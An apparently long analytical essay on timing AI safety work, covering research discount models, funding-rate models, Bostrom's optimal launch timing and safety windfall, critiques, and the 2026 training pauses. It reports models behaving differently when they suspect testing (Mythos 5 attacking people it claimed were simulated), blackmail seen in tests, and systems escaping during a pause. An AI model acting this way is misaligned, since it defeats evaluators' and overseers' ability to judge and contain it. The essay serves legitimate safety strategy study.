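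A good test result is not reliable evidence of alignment if the model recognises the test, but a bad result can still be evidence of an alignment failure. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it suspects a simulation.

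### Which results last

Problem definitions seem to last longest. The definitions of the off-switch problem and reward hacking both still applied after a complete change in how people build AI. But a definition doesn't make anything safer until somebody solves the problem, so its main benefit is to let later researchers start sooner.

People may stop building the kind of system a theorem describes, which would make the theorem less useful even though it is still true. Before backing a theoretical project, funders therefore have reason to check how closely its assumptions match any system that engineers are likely to build.

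Whether a technique carries over depends largely on which features of current models it relies on, and whether more capable models would still have them. Learning from preferences relies on people being able to judge the output, which was true for years but is becoming less so. Monitoring a model's written reasoning relies on the model needing to write it down. A technique that relied only on limits to what a system can physically reach should last longer, although people can get even these limits wrong, as they did in the four simulation incidents.

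Individual tests probably go out of date soonest. A set of tempting tasks can stop being informative between one version of a model and the next. The design of a test can outlast its tasks, however. Comparing a model's behaviour with and without a sign that it is being watched will still be informative when every task in today's tests is out of date, at least until models can always tell whether they are being watched. In the invented example of three research projects, tests for hidden aims ranked first with a k of 0.6, but they would fall behind basic theory if k dropped below 0.24. Tests that models easily recognise could therefore be a poor choice.

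Researchers can change their methods when AI systems change. Christiano went from theories of cooperating programs to learning from human feedback, and Olah and Amodei have worked on safety through every generation of models since 2016. Training researchers may therefore be one of the safer investments for someone who doesn't know what advanced AI will look like. But some of them will help build more capable systems, as Amodei's company does.

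How long a safety result must stay useful depends on how soon the critical systems arrive. A test that works for two years is good enough if they arrive within that time, but nearly worthless if they are twenty years away. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "nearsightedness" for the loss from aiming at a distant problem whose form is still unclear. This is one of several reasons the best kind of work changes as transformative AI approaches.

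## When safety work should be done

Ord introduced the idea of nearsightedness in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. He examined how the value of an hour's work on existential risk depends on its timing. In his example, a researcher spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the largest risk, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI research would have produced the same result. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew what to work on.

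Ord thought direct research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. A few ordinary doubts can produce a discount about that large. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of addressing the right problem, a 40% chance of fitting the systems engineers eventually build, and a 50% chance of finding something others would not have found in time. If these chances are independent, the project has a 10% chance of making a difference.

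### Reasons to start early

Some kinds of work are more valuable when done early. One is what Ord calls course setting, or working out where an effort should be heading. A community that is training the wrong specialists wastes less effort if it finds out in the second year rather than the twentieth. Self-improvement, such as educating researchers or making an organisation less likely to collapse, is also more valuable early because its benefits last for all the years that follow.

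Growth can matter even more, because money earns returns and new recruits recruit others. Ord guesses that an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or fall apart. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for money, influence and supporters than for research, because people can redirect them when the problem becomes clearer.

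With human-level AI expected around 2040 or 2050, Ord recommended mostly course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that. He accepted some early research, mainly because it could show whether the risk was real, win academic respect for the subject or keep a movement going. A reader of Ord's essay made the last point more strongly, arguing that if you only talk about doing research, you attract people who like to talk about research.

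Later events partly support Ord's advice. MIRI's theory of ideal agents mostly didn't fit the systems people went on to build, but the inventors of learning from human preferences would have gained little by waiting.

### Steps that have to follow one another

Ord was less certain of his last reason for starting early, serial depth, than of the others. The examples he knew from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years would be enough, but Soares thinks alignment may need decades.

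Soares illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose it takes 1,000 person-years of research to align an advanced AI. People can do 900 of these in five-year pieces, all at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If advanced AI is 26 years away, researchers have one year to spare. A project that brings AI two years closer would make success impossible, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

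He uses this example against researchers who justify work that makes AI more capable by saying that it helps alignment even more. He thinks they usually speed up the divisible part of the job and use up time that the indivisible part needs. Many people can work simultaneously on observing how current models behave. But finding the right concepts for thinking about minds may take several generations, as he thinks it often has in mathematics and physics. Each generation grows up with a flawed framework, learns enough from it to see what is wrong, and replaces it.

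Soares also finds that leading alignment researchers do little to speed one another up. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, pursued separate programmes, and a talented newcomer usually starts a new one. If every programme needed 30 years, adding more would not produce the first success any sooner.

In practice some programmes would be shorter than others, so variety helps up to a point. Suppose each programme takes between 10 and 50 years to succeed, with every length equally likely. A single programme takes 30 years on average. With three independent programmes the first success comes after 20 years on average, and with nine it comes after 14, but no matter how many there are, it can't come before 10.

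This argument carries more weight if alignment needs new theory. Soares compares alignment research to the development of general relativity and the rebuilding of whole branches of mathematics. Shah and colleagues plan to test and repair existing methods on each new generation of models, which is closer to engineering. Engineers can usually divide up their work once they know what they are trying to build. On that view, the work that must be done in sequence may be a few rounds of testing that take months each.

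Serial depth still matters if AI systems do the research. Trammell points out that no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). They would have to find, build and test possible improvements, probably several times over. AI research has similar limits. Some computations can't start until earlier ones finish, and a million automated researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work.

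Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results directly. But Trammell expects some limit to remain at any given time. The same limits apply to research that makes AI more capable, so they could delay superintelligence and leave more time for safety work. The effect on safety depends on which kind of research has more steps that must be done in sequence. Soares's 25-year figure is also a guess about human researchers, and AI systems have since proved theorems that people had worked on for decades.

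### Preparing for early or late arrival

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and this uncertainty can change which work is best. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt compared work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in 20 to 70 years. Nearly everyone thought the later arrival more likely, but only people already working could prepare for the earlier one.

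His first model counts only the direct value of a little extra work:

value for early AI / value for late AI = (p<sub>early</sub> / p<sub>late</sub>) × (n<sub>early</sub> / n<sub>late</sub>) × (r<sub>late</sub> / r<sub>early</sub>)

Here p is the probability that AI arrives in that period, n is how relevant present work would be to it, and r is the total work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. The last ratio is inverted because returns diminish. On the logarithmic curve, if the late problem eventually receives ten times as much work as the early one, one more unit of work adds a tenth as much to the chance of solving it.

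Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, eight for the first ratio and five for each of the others. The last row below is for his second model.

| Ratio | Median guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 10 | 1.4–30 |
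| Work already done, late to early | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work for early AI is about three times as valuable as work for later AI, even though early AI is less than a quarter as likely.

This assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that the field grows exponentially and that work done now adds to that growth. Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years of work on a problem and the total doubles every five years. One extra researcher-year now raises the total by 1%, and the total stays 1% higher from then on. That 1% amounts to 16 researcher-years after two decades and 1,024 after five decades.

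The late problem gains far more extra work in this way, but it also has far more work already. On a logarithmic curve, a 1% increase in work raises the chance of success equally for both problems, so the comparison depends only on the probabilities and on the percentage that extra work adds today. The researchers guessed that people had already done three times as much work relevant to late AI as to early AI, so an extra unit adds three times as large a percentage to the early total. The value of work for early AI relative to work for late AI is therefore 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work for late AI about one and a half times as valuable.

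The models reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about the extra decades before late AI. In the first, other people do so much work in those decades that today's contribution becomes a small part of the total. In the second, today's contribution grows in proportion to everything else and keeps its share. Preparing for early AI then loses its main advantage, so the second model favors preparing for late AI, which is more likely.

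Cotton-Barratt thought the right answer was between the two. His results also depend heavily on whose guesses we use. Combining the most extreme answers gives results from 0.12 to 153 in the first model, and from 0.17 to 17 in the second. He tentatively favoured more work on early AI, partly because he suspected that people avoid it for a bad reason. If early AI has a 1% chance of happening, those who prepare for it will look as if they wasted their time 99 times out of 100, even if preparing was the right decision.

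### How fast to spend

Funders face a similar choice between spending money now and investing it to spend more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and on influence over AI developers, and how much to save.

Research and influence are stocks that grow with spending and decay with time. With the model's standard settings, the stock of research changes each year by

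(spending on research)<sup>0.3</sup> − 0.03 × (research already accumulated)

The second term is a version of nearsightedness, since research becomes less relevant as AI changes. At this rate, research loses half its value in about 23 years. Influence loses half its value in less than three years, for example because other companies overtake the ones that listened. This favors buying influence late, but Cook and Corlouer also expect competition to make it more expensive, which favors buying it early.

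The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, and the model weights this chance by the probability that AI arrives in each year. A computer then searches for the spending plan that gives the highest overall chance of success, after discounting by 2% a year for other disasters and unforeseen events.

Under the best plan, a funder spends about 5% to 35% of its capital each year. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. The table shows their approximate averages for the best plan's annual spending rate from 2022 to 2030, depending on how hard it is to make AI safe and the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving.

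| Difficulty | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The exponent of 0.3 helps explain why saving does so poorly. If the funder waits a year while the money grows by 20%, the larger sum buys only about 6% more research. Spending steadily over many years is better than spending a large sum in the last one.

Greater difficulty raises the best rate of spending when AI is close and lowers it when AI is far off, probably because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AI is far off, early spending leaves the funder on the flat bottom of the curve, so it is better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part. If AI is close, there isn't time to save up.

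The value of good timing varies in the same way. Compared with a constant 4% a year, the best plan improves the result by 39% if the problem is moderately hard and AI is likely by 2030, but by less than 2% if the problem is hard and AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050.

Cook and Corlouer also tested what happens if funders receive a warning that AI is about to arrive. The result improves by 36% if they can spend 10% of their money in the last six months, and by 56% if they can spend 20% in the last year. The best plan also spends more before the warning, although we might expect a warning to favour saving.

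These results date from 2022. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook, who estimated them, wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The starting budget was out of date within weeks, because more than half of the wealth behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Halving the budget in the model lowers the result by about 31%.

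Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research by anyone but the funder. The omission is harmless if others do very little, but the funder's timing hardly matters if they do a great deal. AI companies now pay for much of the technical research, so the model is a poorer guide to funding that work than to funding work the companies neglect.

### Old models with new dates

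Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have changed even more. Ord (2026) shows in *Broad Timelines* that, over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five. He thinks experts still disagree so widely that nobody should plan around a single date.

Ord gives even odds that transformative AI, which he defines as systems that could take over the world if their aims were wrong and that are doubling the speed of scientific progress, will arrive by 2038. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027* and is known for expecting AI soon, has a wide range. He gives even odds that AI will match top experts at nearly every intellectual task by 2030, but at least a 10% chance that this will happen after 2050.

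Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, which is now only nine years away, so we need a new dividing line to use his models today. March 2031 is convenient. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving by then, which makes early arrival a quarter as likely as late arrival. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by then, a milestone that would probably come somewhat before Ord's. If we leave the other inputs as they were in 2015, the models give these values for early work relative to late work:

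| Source of the dates | Probability ratio | Direct model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord in 2026 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Greenblatt in 2026 | 1 | 15 | 3 |

With Ord's dates, we get almost the same answers as in 2015, except that "early" now means within five years rather than twenty. With Greenblatt's dates, preparing for early AI comes out ahead in both models.

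The other inputs have probably changed too. The direct model depends on how much more work people will have done if AI comes late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If safety research grows by 25% a year, people will have done about nine times as much by 2041 as by 2031, close to the factor of ten in the original model. If it grows by 10% a year, they will have done only 2.6 times as much, and with Ord's dates, work for early and late AI would be about equally valuable.

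The balance of past work may even have reversed. In 2015 the researchers thought most existing work suited late AI, but there has since been a great deal of work on neural networks and language models, which matters most if AI comes soon. If there is now three times as much work suited to early AI as to late AI, the growth model's result with Greenblatt's dates falls from 3 to 0.33. A small field of long-term theory could therefore be a good use of seed money even for someone who thinks AI is as likely to arrive before 2031 as after. But the growth model assumes that the field keeps growing until the deadline, so it suits a new field better than a crowded one.

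### Which dates to plan for

Ord thinks governments give too little weight to the chance that transformative AI comes soon, while people already working on AI safety may give too little weight to the chance that it comes late. For example, a book takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first, writing the book still has 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A project that is several times better than the alternatives can easily remain the best choice after such a reduction. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

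He adds that if AI arrives late, the world will look very different. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have turned voters against AI. Plans that depend on who is in charge today could then be useless, and policies that now seem politically impossible might have become possible.

Greenblatt concludes from the same uncertainty that most people should plan for early AI. He thinks this work does more good because fewer people will have had time to help if AI comes early. It is also easier to target, since we probably know which companies, techniques and political leaders will be involved. Ord agrees that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this is sometimes a stronger reason against a slow project than the chance that AI arrives first. But he thinks some slow projects could do enough good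 to outweigh both concerns.

*Timelines to what?* (2026) puts numbers on this disagreement. Greenblatt has endorsed a rough estimate of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI, with 15% of their importance falling before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The essay counts work before 2029 as three times as effective as work between 2029 and 2036, and work after 2036 as a third as effective. With these weights, the share for the years before 2029 rises from 15% to 44%.

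This can reverse a career decision. Suppose a student could start a two-year master's degree in January 2027 that would make her 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. On Greenblatt's estimate alone, taking the degree does about 3% more good than going straight to work. With the extra weights, it does 26% less. The essay takes these weights from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. But going straight to work would still be better for this student if work before 2029 were only slightly more than 1.2 times as effective as work in the following eight years.

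Forethought accepts that early AI is more neglected and more dangerous, but thinks the comparison should also consider how good the future would be if an AI takeover were prevented, not just whether we avoid extinction or permanent disaster. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, and that may depend on when AI arrives. If AI automates its own research by 2027, a sudden jump in its abilities could let a few people seize power, while if it does so in 2045, authoritarian governments are more likely to be in the lead.

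Two Forethought researchers estimated how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover and transformative AI arrived in either 2027 or 2035. One estimated that the future would be 29% better with the 2035 arrival, and the other estimated 54%. On these numbers, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on the 2027 case only if they could lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The researchers say that on another day they might have rated the 2027 future as better.

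Early work easily passes that threshold if it is anywhere near three times as effective. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should plan for early dates. It suggests dates closer to 2035 for funders, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing a coup, might do best to plan for 2045, when Forethought expects a takeover to be less likely to make their efforts pointless.

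The timing of safety work also depends on which tasks can wait. If transformative AI arrives late, researchers can still write most of the tests that late systems need, and will know more about those systems when they do. They can't make up lost time so easily on theory that needs many successive steps, or on training a new generation of specialists. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, delaying the start of a 12-year research programme from 2027 to 2031 would make it finish three years too late instead of a year early.

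A long research programme can still be useful if transformative AI arrives before it is finished. In *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov argues that people could hand the unfinished agenda to the first AIs capable of doing research, which would otherwise have fewer well-developed ideas to choose from.

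## What more time buys once advanced systems exist

Researchers can learn more about an advanced AI system by studying it than by guessing in advance what it will be like. If developers paused between building such a system and releasing it for general use, a few months of work might achieve more than years of earlier research. This is the best argument for leaving much safety work until late, and it comes from Bostrom, who argued in 2014 for doing as much as possible beforehand. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people should launch a superintelligence, given that research makes it safer every year and that people die while they wait.

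Bostrom's calculations count only the interests of people alive now. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence with good aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that success would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch today or never, launching would give people more years on average unless the chance of extinction was above 97%. If success added only 20 years to the remaining 40, that limit would be 33%.

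### The basic timing model

People can also launch later, when the risk is lower. In Bostrom's basic model, safety research lowers the risk by the same proportion every year:

p(t) = p<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−rt</sup>

Here p<sub>0</sub> is the chance of extinction if people launch today, p(t) is the chance if they launch after t years, and r is the speed of safety progress. A fall of 20% a year corresponds to r = 0.223. The launch time that gives people the most years of life on average is

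t* = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

where m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and each year falls by 20% of what remains. In the first year of waiting, research removes ten percentage points of risk while 2.5% of people die, so waiting is well worth it. Each later year removes less. After 7.3 years the risk is down to 9.8%, and another year would remove only about two points, too little to make up for the deaths. If the risk starts at 25% instead, it reaches 9.8% after 4.2 years.

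If people can wait, early research that halves the starting risk brings the launch forward by 3.1 years, which saves about 7% of the people now alive from dying before it. The risk at launch is the same with or without this research, because it depends only on the death rates and the speed of progress.

If competition makes waiting impossible, the same early research cuts the risk at launch from 50% to 25%. The chance that someone alive today survives until after a successful launch therefore rises from 50% to 75%. If people can wait for the best moment to launch, early research raises that chance only from 75% to 81%. By this measure, early research is about four times as valuable when people have to launch immediately.

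The best wait also depends on how fast research lowers the risk. Bostrom's formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if risk starts at 50% | Best wait if risk starts at 25% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None | 50% or 25% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | None | 32% or 25% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 2.8 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 4.2 years | 9.8% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 2.9 years | 3.4% |
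| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.0% |

Long waits are best only when the starting risk is high and safety progress is slow but still fast enough to justify the delay. Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

Bostrom's refinements change the numbers more than the pattern. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the 7.3-year wait becomes 7.8 years, because the distant centuries they hope to gain count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 5.6 years. Many people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and allowing for this caution makes the wait longer again.

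A better future justifies launching sooner only up to a point. With the same 3% discount rate and 20% yearly progress, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk was below about 20%. At higher risks, people are more likely to reach that future if they wait.

### The safety windfall

Bostrom expects safety research to progress faster once the advanced system exists, whereas the basic model treats every year of research alike. Before then, he expects moderate progress because researchers have to work on the system's predecessors and on theory. Once they have the system, they can probe it under controlled conditions, adjust it directly and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their work. He calls this burst of progress the safety windfall.

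He doesn't expect it to last, because researchers will solve the easiest problems first. He divides the time after the system exists into four phases. The example in the last two columns uses invented numbers and starts from a risk of 40%.

| Pace of safety progress | Bostrom's rough length | Length in the example | Fall in risk in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | Weeks to months | 3 months | 40% to 20% |
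| Fast | About a year | 1 year | 20% to 10% |
| About the same as before the system existed | Several years | 5 years | By a tenth each year, to 6% |
| Very slow | Indefinite | Indefinite | By a fiftieth each year |

By Bostrom's way of counting, the best pause in this example lasts 15 months. The risk falls much faster than people die during those months, but in the following year the risk would fall by only one percentage point while 2.5% of people died. Bostrom finds that the best pause is often a few months or a few years across a wide range of starting risks and rates of progress.

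The timing of the pause also matters a great deal. In the example, one month of work just after the system is built lowers the risk as much as 26 months of work would at the earlier pace of 10% a year. So the best plan can be to build the system quickly and spend some of the time saved on a pause afterwards, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his cases, the system would normally take five years to build, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

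Bostrom assumes, without demonstrating it, that safety research will make a burst of progress once advanced systems exist. Some evidence supports this. MIRI's early theory of ideal agents has had little effect on how developers make language models safe, whereas once Anthropic's staff had models to study, simple changes to training nearly eliminated blackmail in their tests. But hidden faults may matter most in a superintelligence, and we have much less reason to expect a burst of progress there.

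### What the windfall leaves for early work

If a few months of research on the real system are so productive, whether early research is worth doing depends on how much the two kinds of work overlap.

In Bostrom's model, the gains from early research and from studying the finished system don't overlap at all. Suppose early research halves the risk in our example from 40% to 20% before the system exists. The first 15 months of study then cut the risk to a quarter, so it is 5% at launch, compared with 10% without the early research. But if the early research only solved problems that people would have solved in those 15 months anyway, the risk at launch is 10% with or without it. Bostrom's explanation for why progress slows is that people solve the easiest problems first, which suggests there would be some overlap.

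Early work therefore adds most where a short pause can't replace it. A research programme with ten year-long steps that must be done in order won't fit into 15 months, however good the system is to study, but debugging a particular design is hard to start before the design exists and quick to do afterwards. Soares thinks alignment needs several long steps in sequence, and Bostrom thinks the best pause is short. Both can be right only if people take most of those steps before the pause, or if AI systems can take them much faster.

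Early work can also make the pause more productive. If researchers have to spend the first three months of a 15-month pause building tools to examine the system, they use up the most valuable months before they learn anything.

### Launching when the tests allow it

Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk of extinction. Bostrom tries many rates to see how the answer changes, but an actual decision would have to rest on a guess. Suppose people expect a 50% risk to fall by 20% a year, plan to launch after 7.3 years and keep to that date. If the risk falls by only 5% a year instead, it will be 34% at launch rather than 9.8%.

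A fixed date is therefore dangerous. Bostrom also models a developer that uses tests to decide when to deploy. When the system first exists, the developer thinks its risk of causing extinction is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk.

The seven possibilities average 50%, which safety work has reduced to 40% by the first test. The developer's risk estimate then falls to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. For systems that were not very dangerous to begin with, this plan usually leads to a launch within a year or two.

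Tests like these help separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but they are poor at finer distinctions. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight, so telling them apart would take many tests.

The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail in proportion to how dangerous they are. Some current AI systems often consider whether they are being tested, and a dangerous one might pass whenever it noticed a test. If it notices half the time, a pass should lower the developer's estimate only from 40% to 34%, but a developer unaware of the problem would lower it to 24%. Tests that a system can't recognise are therefore among the most useful things to have ready before a pause begins.

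Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

### Whose interests count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström finds Bostrom's case for an early launch abhorrent and says the thought of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares. Bostrom states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this disclaimer makes it too easy to disown the conclusions, and he holds Bostrom responsible for the choice to publish this perspective first and postpone the one that includes future people.

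Häggström is also troubled that launching at once can come out best even when the risk is 95%. In the basic model, this happens only if further research would lower the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, too little to make waiting worthwhile. Someone who expects safety research to make real progress would never get this result. But the 97% limit in the choice between launching now and never launching does show how much risk Bostrom's method allows for the sake of longer lives.

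Häggström thinks Bostrom's analysis mostly ignores what people care about beyond the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives. Old people may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. This leaves out anyone who simply wants humanity to continue. Häggström expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of killing everyone they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000.

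He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Such a vote would reveal a conflict, not visible in the averages, between people with different life expectancies. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 20% a year, the best wait is 2.2 years for someone with ten years left to live and 9.0 years for someone with 60. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. He thinks that giving extra weight to whoever is worst off also makes the best date for society as a whole earlier.

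His risk figure covers only extinction. A takeover that left people alive but permanently powerless would also be a disaster by most standards, but these models don't represent it separately.

Leaving out future generations affects the results most. If the only goal is instead to maximize humanity's chance of survival, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the yearly loss from waiting is 0.1% instead of 2.5%. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 20% a year, the best wait rises from 7 years to 21, and the risk at launch falls from 9.8% to 0.4%. In our windfall example, the best pause rises from 15 months to about 17 years.

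The result that short pauses are best comes mainly from counting only people now alive. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk. The claim that time is most valuable just after the system exists doesn't depend on counting only people now alive.

### Delay and other dangers

A delay leaves humanity exposed to dangers other than AI for longer, so anyone who gives weight to future generations needs to know how large those dangers are. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) compares them with the risk from AI. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point.

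For the other dangers, McAleese uses estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural threats together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, so a year's delay adds 0.0001 percentage points of risk. Nuclear war and climate change each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century. Together, all these dangers add only a few thousandths of a percentage point a year, hundreds of times less than the risk a year of alignment research removes.

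The strongest reason to hurry is the danger from other new technologies. Advances in synthetic biology, for example, could eventually allow almost anyone to cause a catastrophe, and a superintelligence with good aims could help people prevent one. But on McAleese's figures, delay would be harmful only if these technologies added more than one percentage point to the annual risk of catastrophe. A risk of 1% a year amounts to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century, whereas Ord estimates the total existential risk over the century, including from AI, at one in six.

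McAleese and Bostrom disagree mainly about how much harm a delay does. In Bostrom's basic model, McAleese's rate of progress, one percentage point a year, doesn't make up for the deaths during the delay, so the best choice is to launch at once. McAleese counts only permanent disasters for humanity, so the same rate justifies waiting for decades.

The figure of one point a year is a rough guess. McAleese expected progress to speed up with more researchers and a clearer idea of what the first superintelligence would look like, and to slow down as the remaining problems got harder. He assumed that these effects would roughly balance. The figure would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred for nuclear war or asteroids to matter much to the decision, but a much smaller error would make engineered diseases matter.

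Advanced AI may change these dangers before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom thinks systems just short of that level could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the chance of a major war, which would be a reason to keep any pause short. Medical progress could be a reason to allow a longer one. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they would expect to age less during a 50-year wait than they now do in ten years.

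### How a pause can go wrong

In Bostrom's models, all the danger comes at launch, so people can study the finished system for as long as they like without risk. In reality, a dangerous system could escape during a pause, or somebody could steal it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that one of these things happens and causes extinction. In the windfall example, the total risk from the pause and the launch is then 22% with a three-month pause and 23% with a 15-month pause, so the extra year of research doesn't lower it. But if developers have already learned to contain and guard such a system well enough to cut the monthly chance to 0.1%, the total risk with a 15-month pause is 11%. Earlier work on security and containment can therefore halve the total risk, even if it does nothing to improve the system's aims.

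This argument doesn't apply equally to every kind of safety research. Developers can wait until they have a system to study before they address some flaws in its behaviour, but they need to develop the measures for holding it securely beforehand.

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push research into the military. If people stop training large models but keep improving computer chips and algorithms, AI may leap forward when the pause ends. Shah and colleagues' plan to repair safety methods on each new generation of models depends on avoiding such leaps.

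He doesn't estimate how likely any of these effects are, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully rather than an argument that pauses are bad overall. He also notes that even an unsuccessful campaign could help, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

The dangers of a pause depend on who imposes it. Bostrom thinks there are fewest when a company uses some of its technical lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, so such a pause can't last long. A government could impose a longer one but might keep it in place for too long. An international ban could last longer still, but it might become permanent or require a worldwide enforcement system that somebody later abuses.

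He also suggests a more limited agreement if the United States and China are evenly matched. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest computing centres were idle.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading companies voluntarily held back some of their own work.

| Company | When | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | Some reinforcement learning | A security incident and signs of dangerous hacking ability |
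| Anthropic | At least six weeks, November to January | The main training run for its next model | To improve security and alignment first |
| Anthropic | Announced on November 30, no fixed end | General release of new frontier models | To let safety measures keep up |

OpenAI explained the first of these in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The incident involved Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Separately, early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI said its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of such risks, and that it had slowed down to meet those standards.

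OpenAI also introduced automated monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or test.

This resembles the late pause Bostrom recommends, because the company responded to evidence about a model it was already developing and used the time to strengthen its safeguards. But ideally those safeguards would have been ready before training began.

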